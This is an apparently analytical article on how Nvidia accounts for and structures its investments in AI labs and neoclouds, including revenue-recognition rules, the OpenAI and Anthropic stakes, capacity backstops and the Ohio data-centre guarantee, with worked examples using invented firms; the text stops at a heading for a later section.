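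When a lab rents machines from a cloud provider, Nvidia can record the sale once the provider takes control of them, even if the lab won't pay its first month's rent for another six months. Nvidia records the provider's entire purchase at once, while the provider collects rent over the life of the contract.

The seller must also expect the customer to pay. Under an older policy, reproduced in *Revenue Recognition*, Nvidia waited to record a sale until collection was "reasonably assured", and the current standard similarly requires that payment be probable. A customer that has just received $5 billion meets this condition more easily than one with little cash. An investment can therefore help a sale count as revenue, even when the two are separate deals at fair prices.

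### When a payment to a customer reduces revenue

If Halden sells a machine for $100 and hands the buyer $10 back, it has really sold the machine for $90. The accounting standard applies this idea to "consideration payable to a customer", which includes cash, credits and shares. According to Deloitte's *Consideration Payable to a Customer*, it also covers payments to parties that buy the seller's goods or services from the customer. For example, a seller's cash payment to a shop's customers can count, as well as one to the shop. It is less clear whether a lab that rents compute from a cloud provider counts as buying Nvidia's goods, because the lab uses the machines but never owns them.

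The seller doesn't have to deduct a payment if it gets something separate and equally valuable in return. For example, if Halden pays Brightwater a fair price for office software, it can treat the payment as a purchase rather than deduct it. According to RevenueHub's *Consideration Payable to a Customer*, the seller must deduct anything it pays above the fair value of what it receives, or the whole payment if it can't reasonably estimate that value.

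These explanations deal with goods and services, but a purchase of shares raises the same issue. If Nvidia pays $5 billion for SSI shares that are worth $5 billion, it has made an investment, and it reports all of its revenue from selling hardware to SSI. If the shares were worth only $4 billion, the extra $1 billion would look like a discount on the hardware. Nvidia would then deduct that $1 billion and report $4 billion of revenue from a $5 billion order.

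SSI's shares are hard to value because their worth depends mostly on what investors will pay. When several investors buy at the same price, that price is fairly good evidence of the shares' value, because most of those investors have no chips to sell. Nvidia is the only reported investor in SSI's July deal. There is no evidence that it overpaid, but unless others bought at the same price without saying so, outsiders have no independent price from that date to compare with Nvidia's.

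The accounting is different when a seller gives a customer its own shares. Suppose Halden persuades Osier to place a $1 billion order by adding $200 million of Halden shares. Halden would normally record $800 million of revenue, because the shares work as a discount. According to KPMG, the exception is again when the shares are a fair payment for a distinct good or service. Nvidia usually pays cash for the customer's shares instead. If it pays a fair price, it reports more revenue than it would by giving the customer Nvidia shares.

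A seller can also receive a customer's shares without paying cash for them. Crowe's *Accounting for Share-Based Payment From Customers* describes a recent amendment to the US rules for this. The seller must decide whether the shares are payment for its goods, in which case the revenue rules apply first, or part of a separate financing or investment deal. If Nvidia had swapped machines for SSI shares, it would have faced this decision, and its revenue would have depended on an estimate of the shares' value. Nvidia gets a definite sale price by investing cash and then selling for cash, though the economic result may be much the same.

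Nvidia received some securities of this kind in the second quarter, when it obtained warrants, which are rights to buy shares at set prices, in publicly traded companies. It can use them over the next three to five years. Nvidia estimated their value at $824 million on 26 July, using inputs with no market price, and put off recognising most of the corresponding benefit.

Public reports on the SEC's investigation of Nvidia's accounting have not connected it to any of these rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* described the inquiry as in its early stages and noted separate questions about how Nvidia reports sales by country. Last year Nvidia began assigning sales to countries by the location of customers' headquarters instead of their billing addresses, which removed Singapore from its breakdown. It is unclear whether the SEC is looking at that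 change.

### How Nvidia values its shares

Nvidia values listed shares at their market price at the end of each quarter. It records a gain if the price has risen and a loss if the price has fallen, even if it has sold none of the shares.

Private shares have no daily price, so Nvidia records its SSI stake at cost until an event such as a new funding round changes the figure. If other investors later paid twice as much per SSI share as Nvidia did, Nvidia would raise the recorded value of its $5 billion stake to as much as $10 billion. The figure could be lower if the new investors' shares carried better rights, such as priority in repayment, because Nvidia adjusts for such differences.

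Nvidia's own purchases could also count as comparable transactions. If it paid more per SSI share in July 2026 than in 2025, the new price could have led it to revalue the old shares upwards.

When a private company in which Nvidia holds a stake lists its shares, Nvidia reclassifies the stake as a listed holding, and the stake's value starts to follow the market. In the second quarter, Nvidia moved $12.3 billion out of its private holdings, primarily for this reason. The change makes Nvidia's profits more volatile, because a listed stake's value changes constantly, while a private stake can keep the same value for several quarters.

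### Why gains on shares don't count as revenue

Revenue is what customers pay for goods and services. Nvidia subtracts the cost of the goods and its operating expenses from revenue to get operating income. It then adds gains on shares, or subtracts losses, in a line called "Other income, net". After tax, the result is net income, the profit figure usually quoted in headlines.

The table shows how the simplest version of the SSI example would appear in Nvidia's accounts, and adds a later doubling of the share price. It leaves out tax and overheads.

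| Event | Cash | Revenue | Profit | Value of SSI shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys the shares | −$5bn | none | none | +$5bn |
| SSI spends it all on Nvidia hardware | +$3.75bn | +$5bn | +$3.75bn | none |
| Other investors pay twice the price | none | none | +$5bn | +$5bn |

The price increase adds more to profit than the hardware sale does, but brings in no cash. Nvidia's actual results for the three months to April show the same effect. Its operating income was $53.5 billion, but its net income was $58.3 billion, even after tax, because it also recorded $15.9 billion of gains on shares. Operating income is therefore a better guide to how the chip business is doing, although it still includes profit from any sales that Nvidia's investments made possible.

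Free cash flow, a popular measure of how much cash a company generates, also leaves out share purchases. It usually starts with cash from operating activities, where Nvidia lists the money it gets from selling hardware, and subtracts spending on things like buildings and equipment. Nvidia lists the money it spends on shares separately, under investing activities. In the SSI example, Nvidia's free cash flow would rise by $3.75 billion even though the company would end up with $1.25 billion less cash than it started with.

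## Nvidia's stakes in AI labs

On 26 August 2026 Kress told investors on Nvidia's quarterly call that the company had "invested nearly $50 billion in the frontier AI labs". She did not list the labs or say how much each had received. OpenAI probably received the most by a wide margin, followed by Anthropic. Nvidia has also invested in SSI, xAI, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral, but has not disclosed how much.

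These deals differ in how closely they tie Nvidia's money to its chips. The closest tie was in a plan for OpenAI that Nvidia never carried out.

### The $100 billion plan for OpenAI

Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent in September 2025. Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Nvidia pours $100 billion into OpenAI*). Nvidia would invest the money in stages, one for each new gigawatt. The companies expected the first gigawatt to start running on Vera Rubin hardware in the second half of 2026. OpenAI would also make Nvidia its preferred supplier of compute and networking.

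If the stages had been equal, which the announcement did not specify, Nvidia would have invested $10 billion per gigawatt. At Kress's more recent estimate of about $40 billion of revenue per gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, OpenAI would have received a quarter of the hardware's price back as investment. If Nvidia would not otherwise have made any of these sales, a 72% margin would have given it $28.8 billion of additional gross profit per gigawatt. That is $18.8 billion more than it would have invested, and it would also have owned the shares.

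Nvidia's money would have covered only part of the cost of the data centres. Huang said on the August call that a gigawatt of data centre now costs about $60 billion in total. At that price, 10 gigawatts would cost $600 billion, and OpenAI would have needed $500 billion from its own revenue, other investors or lenders.

The companies said that Nvidia's investment would go towards data centre and power capacity. This frees OpenAI's other money for Nvidia's hardware, so in practice the arrangement is almost as circular as giving a customer money for chips.

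Paying in stages protected Nvidia. If OpenAI had stopped after building 3 gigawatts, Nvidia would have invested about $30 billion and would already have sold the hardware for that capacity. The stages also gave OpenAI a reason to choose Nvidia's chips, because a gigawatt of another company's chips would have brought in no money from Nvidia. The plan resembled a volume discount in this respect, but Nvidia would have received shares for its money, so the size of any real discount would have depended on the price it paid for them.

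The plan was never binding, and in late January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that it had stalled after some people inside Nvidia expressed doubts. The Journal's unnamed sources said Huang had privately criticised a lack of discipline in OpenAI's business and worried about the competition it faced. Huang called the suggestion that he was unhappy with OpenAI "nonsense". On 1 February he told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’*). He said OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to that amount, and that Nvidia would decide on each funding round separately.

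Huang's description fits the documents, since a letter of intent usually leaves the binding contract for later and "up to $100 billion" sets no minimum. But the companies had published a total, a schedule and a rule for releasing the money, so people had reason to treat the announcement as a serious plan. Nvidia listed the 10-gigawatt partnership among its highlights when it published results in November 2025. When reporters asked in February whether the first gigawatt was on schedule, Huang said that was "up to OpenAI".

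### The $30 billion investment that replaced it

Later in February, OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest $30 billion in its new funding round. Huang had told reporters in Taipei that the investment could be Nvidia's largest ever but would be nowhere near $100 billion.

The new investment is an ordinary purchase of shares. As far as is publicly known, the $30 billion does not depend on how many gigawatts of Nvidia systems OpenAI installs, though OpenAI still intends to use a great deal of Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia therefore has weaker protection than under the original plan, since it could pay for the shares in full and still sell OpenAI fewer chips than it expected.

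In the quarter from 26 January to 26 April, Nvidia spent $18.6 billion on securities of private companies, a category that includes OpenAI. Even if all of that went to OpenAI, $11.4 billion of the $30 billion was still unpaid at the end of the quarter. Nvidia then had $27 billion of investment commitments outstanding, which it expected to pay by the end of January 2027, subject to "certain contingencies". It did not name the recipients or describe the contingencies. Nvidia spent enough on shares in the following quarter to pay OpenAI the rest, but its published totals don't show whether it did.

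Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI fell from as much as $100 billion to $30 billion, but OpenAI apparently kept most or all of its planned purchases of Nvidia hardware. Kress said in August that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia compute, compared with at least 10 gigawatts in the letter of intent. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 12 gigawatts include systems that OpenAI already uses.

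Nvidia takes in $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, according to Kress's figures for its last two hardware generations, so 12 gigawatts would bring it $300 billion to $480 billion. The $30 billion investment is 6% to 10% of that, so OpenAI will have to buy or rent nearly all of the hardware with other money.

OpenAI may never have needed $100 billion from Nvidia to buy this much compute. Or Nvidia may have replaced some of the money with a different kind of help, because in August it also agreed to guarantee payments for a data centre site in Ohio that OpenAI will use. The guarantee covers a 4.25-gigawatt project, more than a third of the 12 gigawatts, so the equity investment alone understates Nvidia's support for OpenAI.

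### Anthropic's 2025 agreement

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reached its first investment agreement with Nvidia in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic would buy $30 billion of compute from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic and Nvidia would also work together on future chips and on adapting Anthropic's models to them.

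The $30 billion Anthropic promised to spend on Azure goes to Microsoft, and only part of it can reach Nvidia, through Microsoft's purchases of AI systems. Even if Anthropic had received the full $15 billion in investments and spent it all on Azure, that would have covered only half of its commitment. Fortune wrote that Anthropic would buy the capacity "in turn", which implies an exchange. The companies announced the investments and the cloud purchase together, but they published no condition that releases Nvidia's money as Anthropic uses Azure.

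Anthropic raised $30 billion in early 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. The round included "portions" of the $15 billion that Nvidia and Microsoft had already committed, according to *Anthropic’s $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX*, a news summary that gives no amount for either company.

### Nvidia's purchase at Anthropic's flotation

In September 2026, two people told Reuters that Nvidia was in talks to become an anchor investor in Anthropic's share offering, which would mean agreeing in advance to buy a large block of shares. One of them said Nvidia might invest up to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO, sources say* (2026). Anthropic filed publicly for the listing in October and set the share price on 18 November.

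Nvidia agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the details from the final prospectus, the document that describes the shares to investors. At $83 a share, the investment buys 120,481,927 shares, or 0.91% of the company. That price values Anthropic at about $1.10 trillion, counting only the shares already issued. Anthropic arranged for the sale to Nvidia to close immediately after the public offering.

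Nvidia paid the same price as the public, so there is little reason to suspect it overpaid for the customer's shares to win orders.

It is less clear whether the $10 billion was new money. Cape Fear Advisors suggested that it fulfils the 2025 agreement, which was also for up to $10 billion, but said this was its own inference. The early 2026 funding round is evidence against this. If Nvidia invested any of the agreed money in that round, less than $10 billion of it was left by November, so at least part of the purchase at the flotation must have been additional. Nvidia's total investment in Anthropic would then be more than $10 billion and could be as much as $20 billion.

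Nvidia may therefore hold more than the 0.91%. US rules require a prospectus to identify shareholders with more than 5% of a company, so Anthropic could leave out a smaller stake that Nvidia already had. Even if Nvidia had invested its full $10 billion at the $380 billion valuation, it would have bought about 2.6%.

Nvidia reported $20 billion of investment commitments in November, but Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that Nvidia's results did not show whether the Anthropic purchase was among them. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a separate comparison of company filings from 2026, found 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, but both sides named each other in only four. Anthropic named Nvidia, but Nvidia had last named Anthropic in a quarterly report from November 2025.

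Nvidia's shares give it little say in how Anthropic chooses its chips. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026). Anthropic has also created shares without ordinary voting rights, and its "strategic business partners" hold most of them.

### Anthropic's other suppliers

Six other suppliers bought Anthropic shares alongside Nvidia, bringing the total to $26 billion. Google also invested $10 billion; AMD $2.5 billion; Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each; and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC $500 million. Investing in customers is therefore common among AI labs' suppliers, and some of Nvidia's rivals attach more explicit conditions.

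AMD, which makes competing GPUs, has the clearest link between investing in Anthropic and supplying it with chips. It promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's equity as part of a hardware supply agreement in July, and its share purchase counts towards that total. None of Nvidia's investments in Anthropic is known to be part of a chip supply contract.

Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April, with $10 billion payable immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones (Fortune, 2026). According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Google can tie that $30 billion to revenue targets. Anthropic would then earn the money by selling its own products, whereas the abandoned Nvidia plan would have paid OpenAI for installing Nvidia's hardware.

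Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, provides Anthropic with credit. Anthropic owes Broadcom about $125.2 billion of rent over a five-year lease, according to Cape Fear Advisors' account of the prospectus. Rijo describes $42 billion of notes, at 9% interest, that cover Anthropic's chip rent. The interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so the debt would double in about eight years if Anthropic repaid nothing. This is a more direct form of vendor financing than Nvidia's share purchase, because Broadcom is lending Anthropic the money to pay Broadcom's own bill.

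Anthropic also gets much of its compute from chips that Nvidia does not make. inter.capital, an investment site, lists up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips and, for 2027 to 2031, about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs. Anthropic uses Nvidia hardware through other companies. It owes Microsoft at least $47.2 billion through June 2033, more than the $30 billion announced in 2025. It also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use Colossus, a group of data centres full of Nvidia GPUs, although either side can end that contract with 90 days' notice.

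Nvidia's $10 billion investment is small compared with Anthropic's compute commitments and cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates that Anthropic has made roughly $800 billion of compute commitments and had about $131 billion on hand before the flotation. Nvidia's investment increased that cash by about 8%. It is hard to believe that Anthropic needed this money to order more chips in November, although it had less cash when Nvidia's earlier money arrived.

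### xAI, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral

xAI is Elon Musk's lab and the maker of the Grok models. It named Nvidia as a strategic investor in a $20 billion funding round in January 2026, but did not disclose Nvidia's part. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI the following month, so xAI's shareholders now have an interest in a much larger business that launches rockets and rents out data centres.

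A November 2025 Fortune report, citing PitchBook, listed a $6 billion investment by Nvidia in xAI that month and a $6.6 billion investment in OpenAI in October. The OpenAI figure is almost certainly too high, because Nvidia spent only $4.95 billion on shares in all companies in the nine months to late October 2025, according to Osmonbekov. PitchBook may have attributed a whole funding round to Nvidia. The xAI figure could contain the same mistake, so it does not reliably show what Nvidia paid.

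xAI clearly uses a lot of Nvidia hardware, and its parent company is among the first buyers of Nvidia's new Vera processors. The companies have not published a commitment by xAI to buy a set amount in return for the investment. Because SpaceX rents Colossus to Anthropic, some of the demand for those machines also comes from another lab in which Nvidia has invested. An outsider who counted Anthropic's spending and SpaceX's hardware purchases as two separate sources of demand would be counting some of the same computing twice.

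Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, announced a partnership with Nvidia in March 2026 to deploy at least 1 gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. The companies said Nvidia had also made a significant investment in the lab but did not disclose the amount. The hardware would bring Nvidia about $40 billion, far more than a young lab is likely to have. The lab will probably need more investors or a cloud company willing to buy the systems and rent them out. SSI's deal four months later had a similar form but no published number of gigawatts.

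The French lab Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, in what *Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO* (Stanciuc, 2026) described as Europe's largest AI funding round. Nvidia took part, but the size of its contribution is not public. Nvidia already regarded Mistral as an important source of demand, and in its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) named it with Anthropic and OpenAI among the model builders increasing their spending on compute.

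### Investing in labs that design their own chips

Several of the labs Nvidia funds want to depend on it less. On the August call, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya asked Huang why Nvidia was investing in OpenAI and Anthropic when both were designing their own chips. OpenAI had just announced a chip called Jalapeño, which the company claims outperforms Nvidia's hardware on some workloads, according to Axios' *Nvidia almighty*.

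Huang answered that many such chips only run finished models, for a single cloud or service. Nvidia's systems can also prepare data and train models, and nearly every cloud offers them. He expected both labs to remain customers for a very long time. He also defended the stakes purely as investments, saying his only regret was not investing "more and sooner".

Nvidia's stakes are too small to make up for much of the sales it would lose if a lab switched to its own chips. A lab that saved money by switching would become more profitable, and Nvidia would own part of the gain. But suppose Anthropic moved $1 billion of spending from Nvidia's chips to its own and saved $300 million. The 0.91% that Nvidia bought at the flotation would entitle it to less than $3 million of the saving, while it would lose up to $1 billion of sales. The stakes might still be excellent investments because the labs are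 growing so quickly.

A closer working relationship with the labs might be worth more to Nvidia. Its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and SSI all include cooperation on future hardware, which could help Nvidia design systems that labs prefer to their own. Nvidia may not have needed to invest to get this cooperation, since a lab that plans to use millions of its GPUs already has good reason to tell Nvidia what it needs.

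Nvidia also competes with the labs. It develops its own openly available models, Nemotron, and in August it reportedly agreed to buy Hugging Face, a major site for distributing models, for $13 billion. The minority stakes covered here exclude that deal because it would be a takeover.

### What the nearly $50 billion could include

Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI and the maximum of $10 billion under its 2025 agreement with Anthropic add up to $40 billion, which leaves a little under $10 billion of Kress's total for all other labs. SSI's reported $5 billion could account for part of that, and Nvidia had announced the deal a month before the call. But Kress did not name SSI, and a larger stake in xAI could also account for the difference.

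It is also unclear whether Nvidia had paid the whole amount. Kress said Nvidia had "invested" the money, then called it a "meaningful commitment". A month earlier, Nvidia still had $25 billion of investment commitments to pay. If her total included money promised to labs but not yet paid, Nvidia had paid less than $50 billion by August.

Kress described the sum as a small fraction of Nvidia's expected free cash flow "over the same period", but didn't specify the period. Nvidia's free cash flow in the quarter to April was about $48.6 billion, roughly equal to the lab investments. If Nvidia made most of them within a year, they would equal about 25% of annual free cash flow at that rate. Nvidia can clearly afford this, but calling it a "small fraction" is generous.

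Nvidia's investments are also concentrated, because OpenAI's $30 billion would be about 60% of the total if Kress counted it in full. They are less evenly spread than demand, which Nvidia (2026) said in August now came from many labs, whereas a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout".

Her total predates both the Mistral round and Anthropic's flotation. If the $10 billion for Anthropic was entirely new, Nvidia's lab investments have since reached nearly $60 billion, plus whatever it invested in Mistral. The similarity to the $58.1 billion that Nvidia spent on shares in the nine months to October is a coincidence, because that figure includes stakes in suppliers and cloud companies and excludes the Anthropic purchase, which came in November. PitchBook's much larger figure of more than $750 billion covers financing deals and partnerships involving Nvidia as well as investments,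 Axios reported, so most of it is not Nvidia's money.

The table lists the labs with the largest known or reported amounts first.

| Lab and date | Nvidia's investment | Known payments | Related compute plans | Link between money and compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2025 | Up to $100bn, abandoned | None under this plan | At least 10 gigawatts | Money released for each gigawatt deployed |
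| OpenAI, February 2026 | $30bn | At most $18.6bn by 26 April; later payments undisclosed | About 12 gigawatts, existing and planned | None known |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Up to $10bn | Nvidia and Microsoft paid part of their joint $15bn in early 2026 | $30bn of Microsoft cloud capacity | Announced together, with no published condition |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $10bn, possibly overlapping with the 2025 agreement | Due immediately after the flotation | None announced with the purchase | None known |
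| SSI, July 2026 | $5bn, according to press reports | Undisclosed | About ten times its previous compute within 12 months | SSI says the investment will pay for the expansion; no published duty to buy from Nvidia |
| xAI, January 2026 | Undisclosed part of a $20bn round | Undisclosed | No published total | None known |
| Thinking Machines Lab, March 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | At least 1 gigawatt | Announced together, with no published condition |
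| Mistral, September 2026 | Undisclosed part of a €3bn round | Undisclosed | No published total | None known |

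## Nvidia's support for cloud providers and data centres

Nvidia supports AI labs mostly by buying their shares, but it supports cloud companies and data centre projects mainly by promising to pay if customers don't. By 25 October 2026 it had committed $32 billion to neoclouds for computing capacity and had agreed to guarantee up to $118 billion of other companies' payments. It had invested a little over $7 billion directly in neoclouds.

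### Shares in neoclouds

Lenders usually will not finance the full cost of a neocloud's chips and buildings, so the neocloud has to find the rest. Parekh (2026) explained in *AI: Nvidia’s $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* that Nvidia's equity helps to fill this gap. The gap is harder to fill when borrowing is expensive, and in October investors were demanding a yield of more than 15% on CoreWeave's bonds.

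Nvidia announced investments in three listed neoclouds in the first five months of 2026.

| Neocloud | Date | Nvidia's investment | Capacity planned alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | January 2026 | $2bn, at $87.20 a share | More than 5 gigawatts by 2030 |
| Nebius | March 2026 | $2bn | More than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |
| IREN | May 2026 | Right to buy up to $2.1bn of shares, at $70 each | Up to 5 gigawatts |

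At Kress's estimate of $40 billion of Nvidia revenue per gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, each of these plans would involve about $200 billion of hardware. A $2 billion investment from Nvidia can help a neocloud start building, but it covers only 1% of that amount. Even if lenders financed 80% of the hardware, the neocloud would still need to raise $40 billion, of which Nvidia's investment would supply 5%.

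The plans are also large compared with what neoclouds have built so far. Kress told investors on Nvidia's August call that its neocloud partners would end 2026 with a combined 8 gigawatts of installed capacity, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN alone are aiming for about 15 gigawatts in these plans. The figures are targets rather than orders, so they do not represent sales that Nvidia has already secured.

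Nvidia's deal with IREN, which used to concentrate on mining bitcoin, differs from the other two because Nvidia doesn't have to invest. It can buy up to 30 million IREN shares at $70 each over five years, but would normally do so only if they were trading above that price, so IREN may never receive the $2.1 billion. The right to buy still has value, and is probably among the warrants in public companies that Nvidia valued at $824 million in July. Those warrants had a notional value of $4.8 billion, which appears to be what Nvidia would pay to use them all.

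The three investments add up to $6.1 billion if Nvidia uses its full right to buy IREN shares. Parekh's total of more than $7 billion also includes money that Nvidia has only agreed to invest, and the difference is presumably made up of smaller or older stakes. Nvidia's total may soon grow. Dina (2026), in *Huang: neocloud demand is 'off the charts'*, reported in October that Nvidia was in talks to back Firmus, an Australian neocloud whose stock market flotation had failed, though this investment is not confirmed.

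### Promises to buy unsold capacity

Nvidia has also promised to rent machines that neoclouds can't rent out to anyone else. It made such a promise to CoreWeave in September 2025, in an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Until April 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave doesn't sell to other customers. If demand collapses, Nvidia will have to rent back machines it sold to CoreWeave. This promise could cost Nvidia about three times as much as the CoreWeave shares it bought four months later.

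Nvidia described a more elaborate version in August 2026. Kress said that lenders typically want to see one customer commit to a data centre's entire capacity for many years before they will finance it. That is a poor fit for a neocloud that has many smaller customers, such as start-ups, ordinary companies and governments. Nvidia's "revenue-sharing structure" is meant to let the neocloud borrow without finding a single large tenant. It works as follows:

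1. Nvidia makes a take-or-pay commitment on part of the site's capacity, which guarantees the neocloud a minimum income.
2. Lenders consider that minimum income and decide whether to finance the site.
3. The neocloud uses the loan, together with its own money, to buy Nvidia's systems.
4. The neocloud rents the machines to customers, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as they take up the capacity.
5. If the neocloud's revenue rises above the minimum, Nvidia receives a share of the excess.

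Nvidia added in its August 10-Q that the neocloud can stop providing the capacity to Nvidia at any time and sell it to someone else at a better price. Nvidia has no matching right to withdraw when prices fall. In effect, Nvidia has sold the neocloud insurance against weak demand, with its share of the revenue as the premium. Nvidia collects that premium only when the neocloud does well, so it receives nothing in the years when it has to pay out.

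### A worked example of revenue sharing

Suppose Brightwater, the invented neocloud, builds a site that would earn $1 billion a year if fully rented. Brightwater needs $600 million a year to run the site and repay its loan. It buys $2 billion of hardware from Halden, the invented chip maker, which makes $1.5 billion of gross profit on the sale at a 75% gross margin.

Halden guarantees Brightwater an income of $600 million a year for five years. In return it gets 20% of any revenue above that amount. (Nvidia has not published its actual percentages.)

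| Demand | Customers pay per year | Halden's payment or receipt per year | Brightwater has left per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $1,000m | Receives $80m | $320m |
| Moderate | $600m | None | None |
| Weak | $250m | Pays $350m | None |

With full demand, Halden receives $400 million over the five years on top of its profit from the hardware, which is what Kress meant by getting "paid twice".

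If demand is weak, Halden pays Brightwater $1.75 billion over the five years. It made $1.5 billion on the hardware, so it loses $250 million overall unless it can make good use of the idle machines. Halden breaks even if customers pay an average of $300 million a year, less than a third of what a full site would earn.

So the hardware profit is large enough that Halden loses money on the deal only if demand is very poor. But that profit counts only if the hardware sale would not have happened without the deal. If it would have happened anyway, the deal is attractive only if weak demand is unlikely, because Halden could receive up to $80 million a year but might have to pay up to $600 million a year.

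The lenders are willing to lend because they get their money back in all three cases. Kress said that "we're not making loans" and that independent lenders judge each deal on its merits. Both statements can be true, but in the weak case Halden pays for losses that would otherwise fall on Brightwater and its lenders. The lenders are therefore partly judging Halden's ability to pay, and they can worry less about demand for the computers.

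The wording of a contract could change these results a lot. The example assumes that Halden tops up Brightwater's total income to $600 million. Halden might instead have promised to rent 60% of the site and to pay for that whole share until other customers had filled the remaining 40%. In the weak case, it would then pay the full $600 million a year, and Brightwater would make a comfortable profit from a mostly idle site.

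### The size of the capacity commitments

Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds for capacity stood at $36 billion on 26 July, which is what it would owe if nobody else took the capacity. The first $6 billion would be due in fiscal 2028, followed by $6 billion to $8 billion a year through fiscal 2031 and a total of $9 billion after that.

By the end of the third quarter the total had fallen to $32 billion, according to Kress's November remarks, reported by Osmonbekov. Outsiders can infer little about demand from the $4 billion drop, because the commitments shrink both when outside customers rent the machines and when Nvidia uses them for its own research, while any new agreements signed in the quarter would have raised the total.

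Nvidia has also signed about $20 billion of data centre leases that it expects to hand over to other companies. The leases last about 15 years and should begin in fiscal 2028 and 2029. Nvidia is the tenant, so it owes the rent unless another company takes over the lease. A company that landlords won't accept as a tenant today could therefore end up in a building that Nvidia reserved for it.

Nvidia has also committed $29 billion to rent cloud computing for its own work, including its Nemotron models and its software for self-driving cars. This is an ordinary business cost, but it also supports Nvidia's customers if some of the money goes to neoclouds that bought its chips. Nvidia does not say which cloud companies receive the money. It lists the $29 billion separately from the $36 billion, and the two should stay separate.

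### Guarantees for neoclouds' leases

Nvidia's credit guarantees for neoclouds were fairly small in July, with a maximum of $3.5 billion. They cover leases for "land, power, and shell", meaning the site, its electricity supply and the building without computers.

The amount at risk falls as the neoclouds pay their rent over five to seven years. They have also put $712 million in escrow, which would cover part of any loss. Nvidia judged the market value of these guarantees to be insignificant, which suggests it saw little chance of having to pay much. But this is Nvidia's own estimate, and the guarantees have no public market price.

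### The PORTS-Pike guarantee

The guarantee for OpenAI's data centre in Ohio is about 30 times as large. On 27 July, the day of the SSI announcement, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) was one of the reports of a possible $250 billion guarantee. In August Nvidia signed guarantees capped at a combined $105 billion. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) cites reports that Kress was responsible for the reduction.

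The July and August figures may have covered different things. Huang estimates that a complete gigawatt of data centre costs about $60 billion, so the planned 4.25 gigawatts would cost about $255 billion, close to the figure in the July reports. About two-thirds of that would be Nvidia hardware. The August guarantee excludes the computers and covers only parts of the rent and power bills. If the July proposal was to support the whole project's cost, Nvidia may have reduced its exposure mainly by leaving out the chips. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and the match could be a coincidence.

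Three companies have a role in the deal:

- SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is building the site through affiliated companies on the PORTS Technology Campus in Pike County. It receives the rent, and it or its affiliates would presumably borrow the money for construction.
- OpenAI will use the site. An affiliate of OpenAI is the tenant and will sign a 20-year lease for each of nine phases.
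- Nvidia promises to cover defined parts of the tenant's rent and power payments after certain defaults.

The guarantee lets SB Energy's lenders rely partly on Nvidia's credit instead of OpenAI's. According to Parekh, Nvidia also has a stake in SB Energy, so it owns shares in both the landlord and its tenant, OpenAI.

Nvidia doesn't yet owe anything under this guarantee. Each part generally takes effect when the lease for that phase begins, and Nvidia expects the first phase to be finished in fiscal 2029 (roughly calendar 2028). The guaranteed amount then rises as SB Energy completes more phases and falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

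For this reason Nvidia's exposure at any one time may never reach $105 billion. If the nine phases were equal, each would carry about $11.7 billion of guarantees. If one phase also opened each year and each guarantee fell evenly to zero over 20 years, the total would peak at about $84 billion when the ninth phase opened. The first phase would then be eight years old, with 60% of its guarantee left. If SB Energy finished all the phases at once, the peak would be the full $105 billion. The real schedule is not public in this much detail.

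The guarantee ends early if OpenAI achieves a satisfactory credit rating, since lenders would no longer need Nvidia's help. If OpenAI struggles, the guarantee lasts for the full 20 years, so it stays in force in just the situations in which Nvidia might have to pay.

### What Nvidia gets from the Ohio site

In exchange for the guarantees, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. This ties Nvidia's support to its chips more clearly than any known condition on its current investments in labs. OpenAI can still use its own chips or a rival's at other sites.

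At $40 billion per gigawatt, filling the site once would bring Nvidia about $170 billion. Kress argued that the greater benefit would come from repeat sales, because the building should stand for decades while customers replace the computers inside it several times.

Exclusivity doesn't ensure those sales, though. It prevents OpenAI from filling the site with other companies' systems, but Nvidia has not disclosed any requirement that OpenAI fill it by a certain date or replace old machines on a fixed schedule. OpenAI still needs money for the hardware, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

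Nvidia has an option, at its sole discretion, to support another 3.8 gigawatts at the same site. If it guaranteed the same amount per gigawatt as for the first 4.25, this would add about $94 billion of guarantees and nearly double the headline figure.

### A second lab and the total in November

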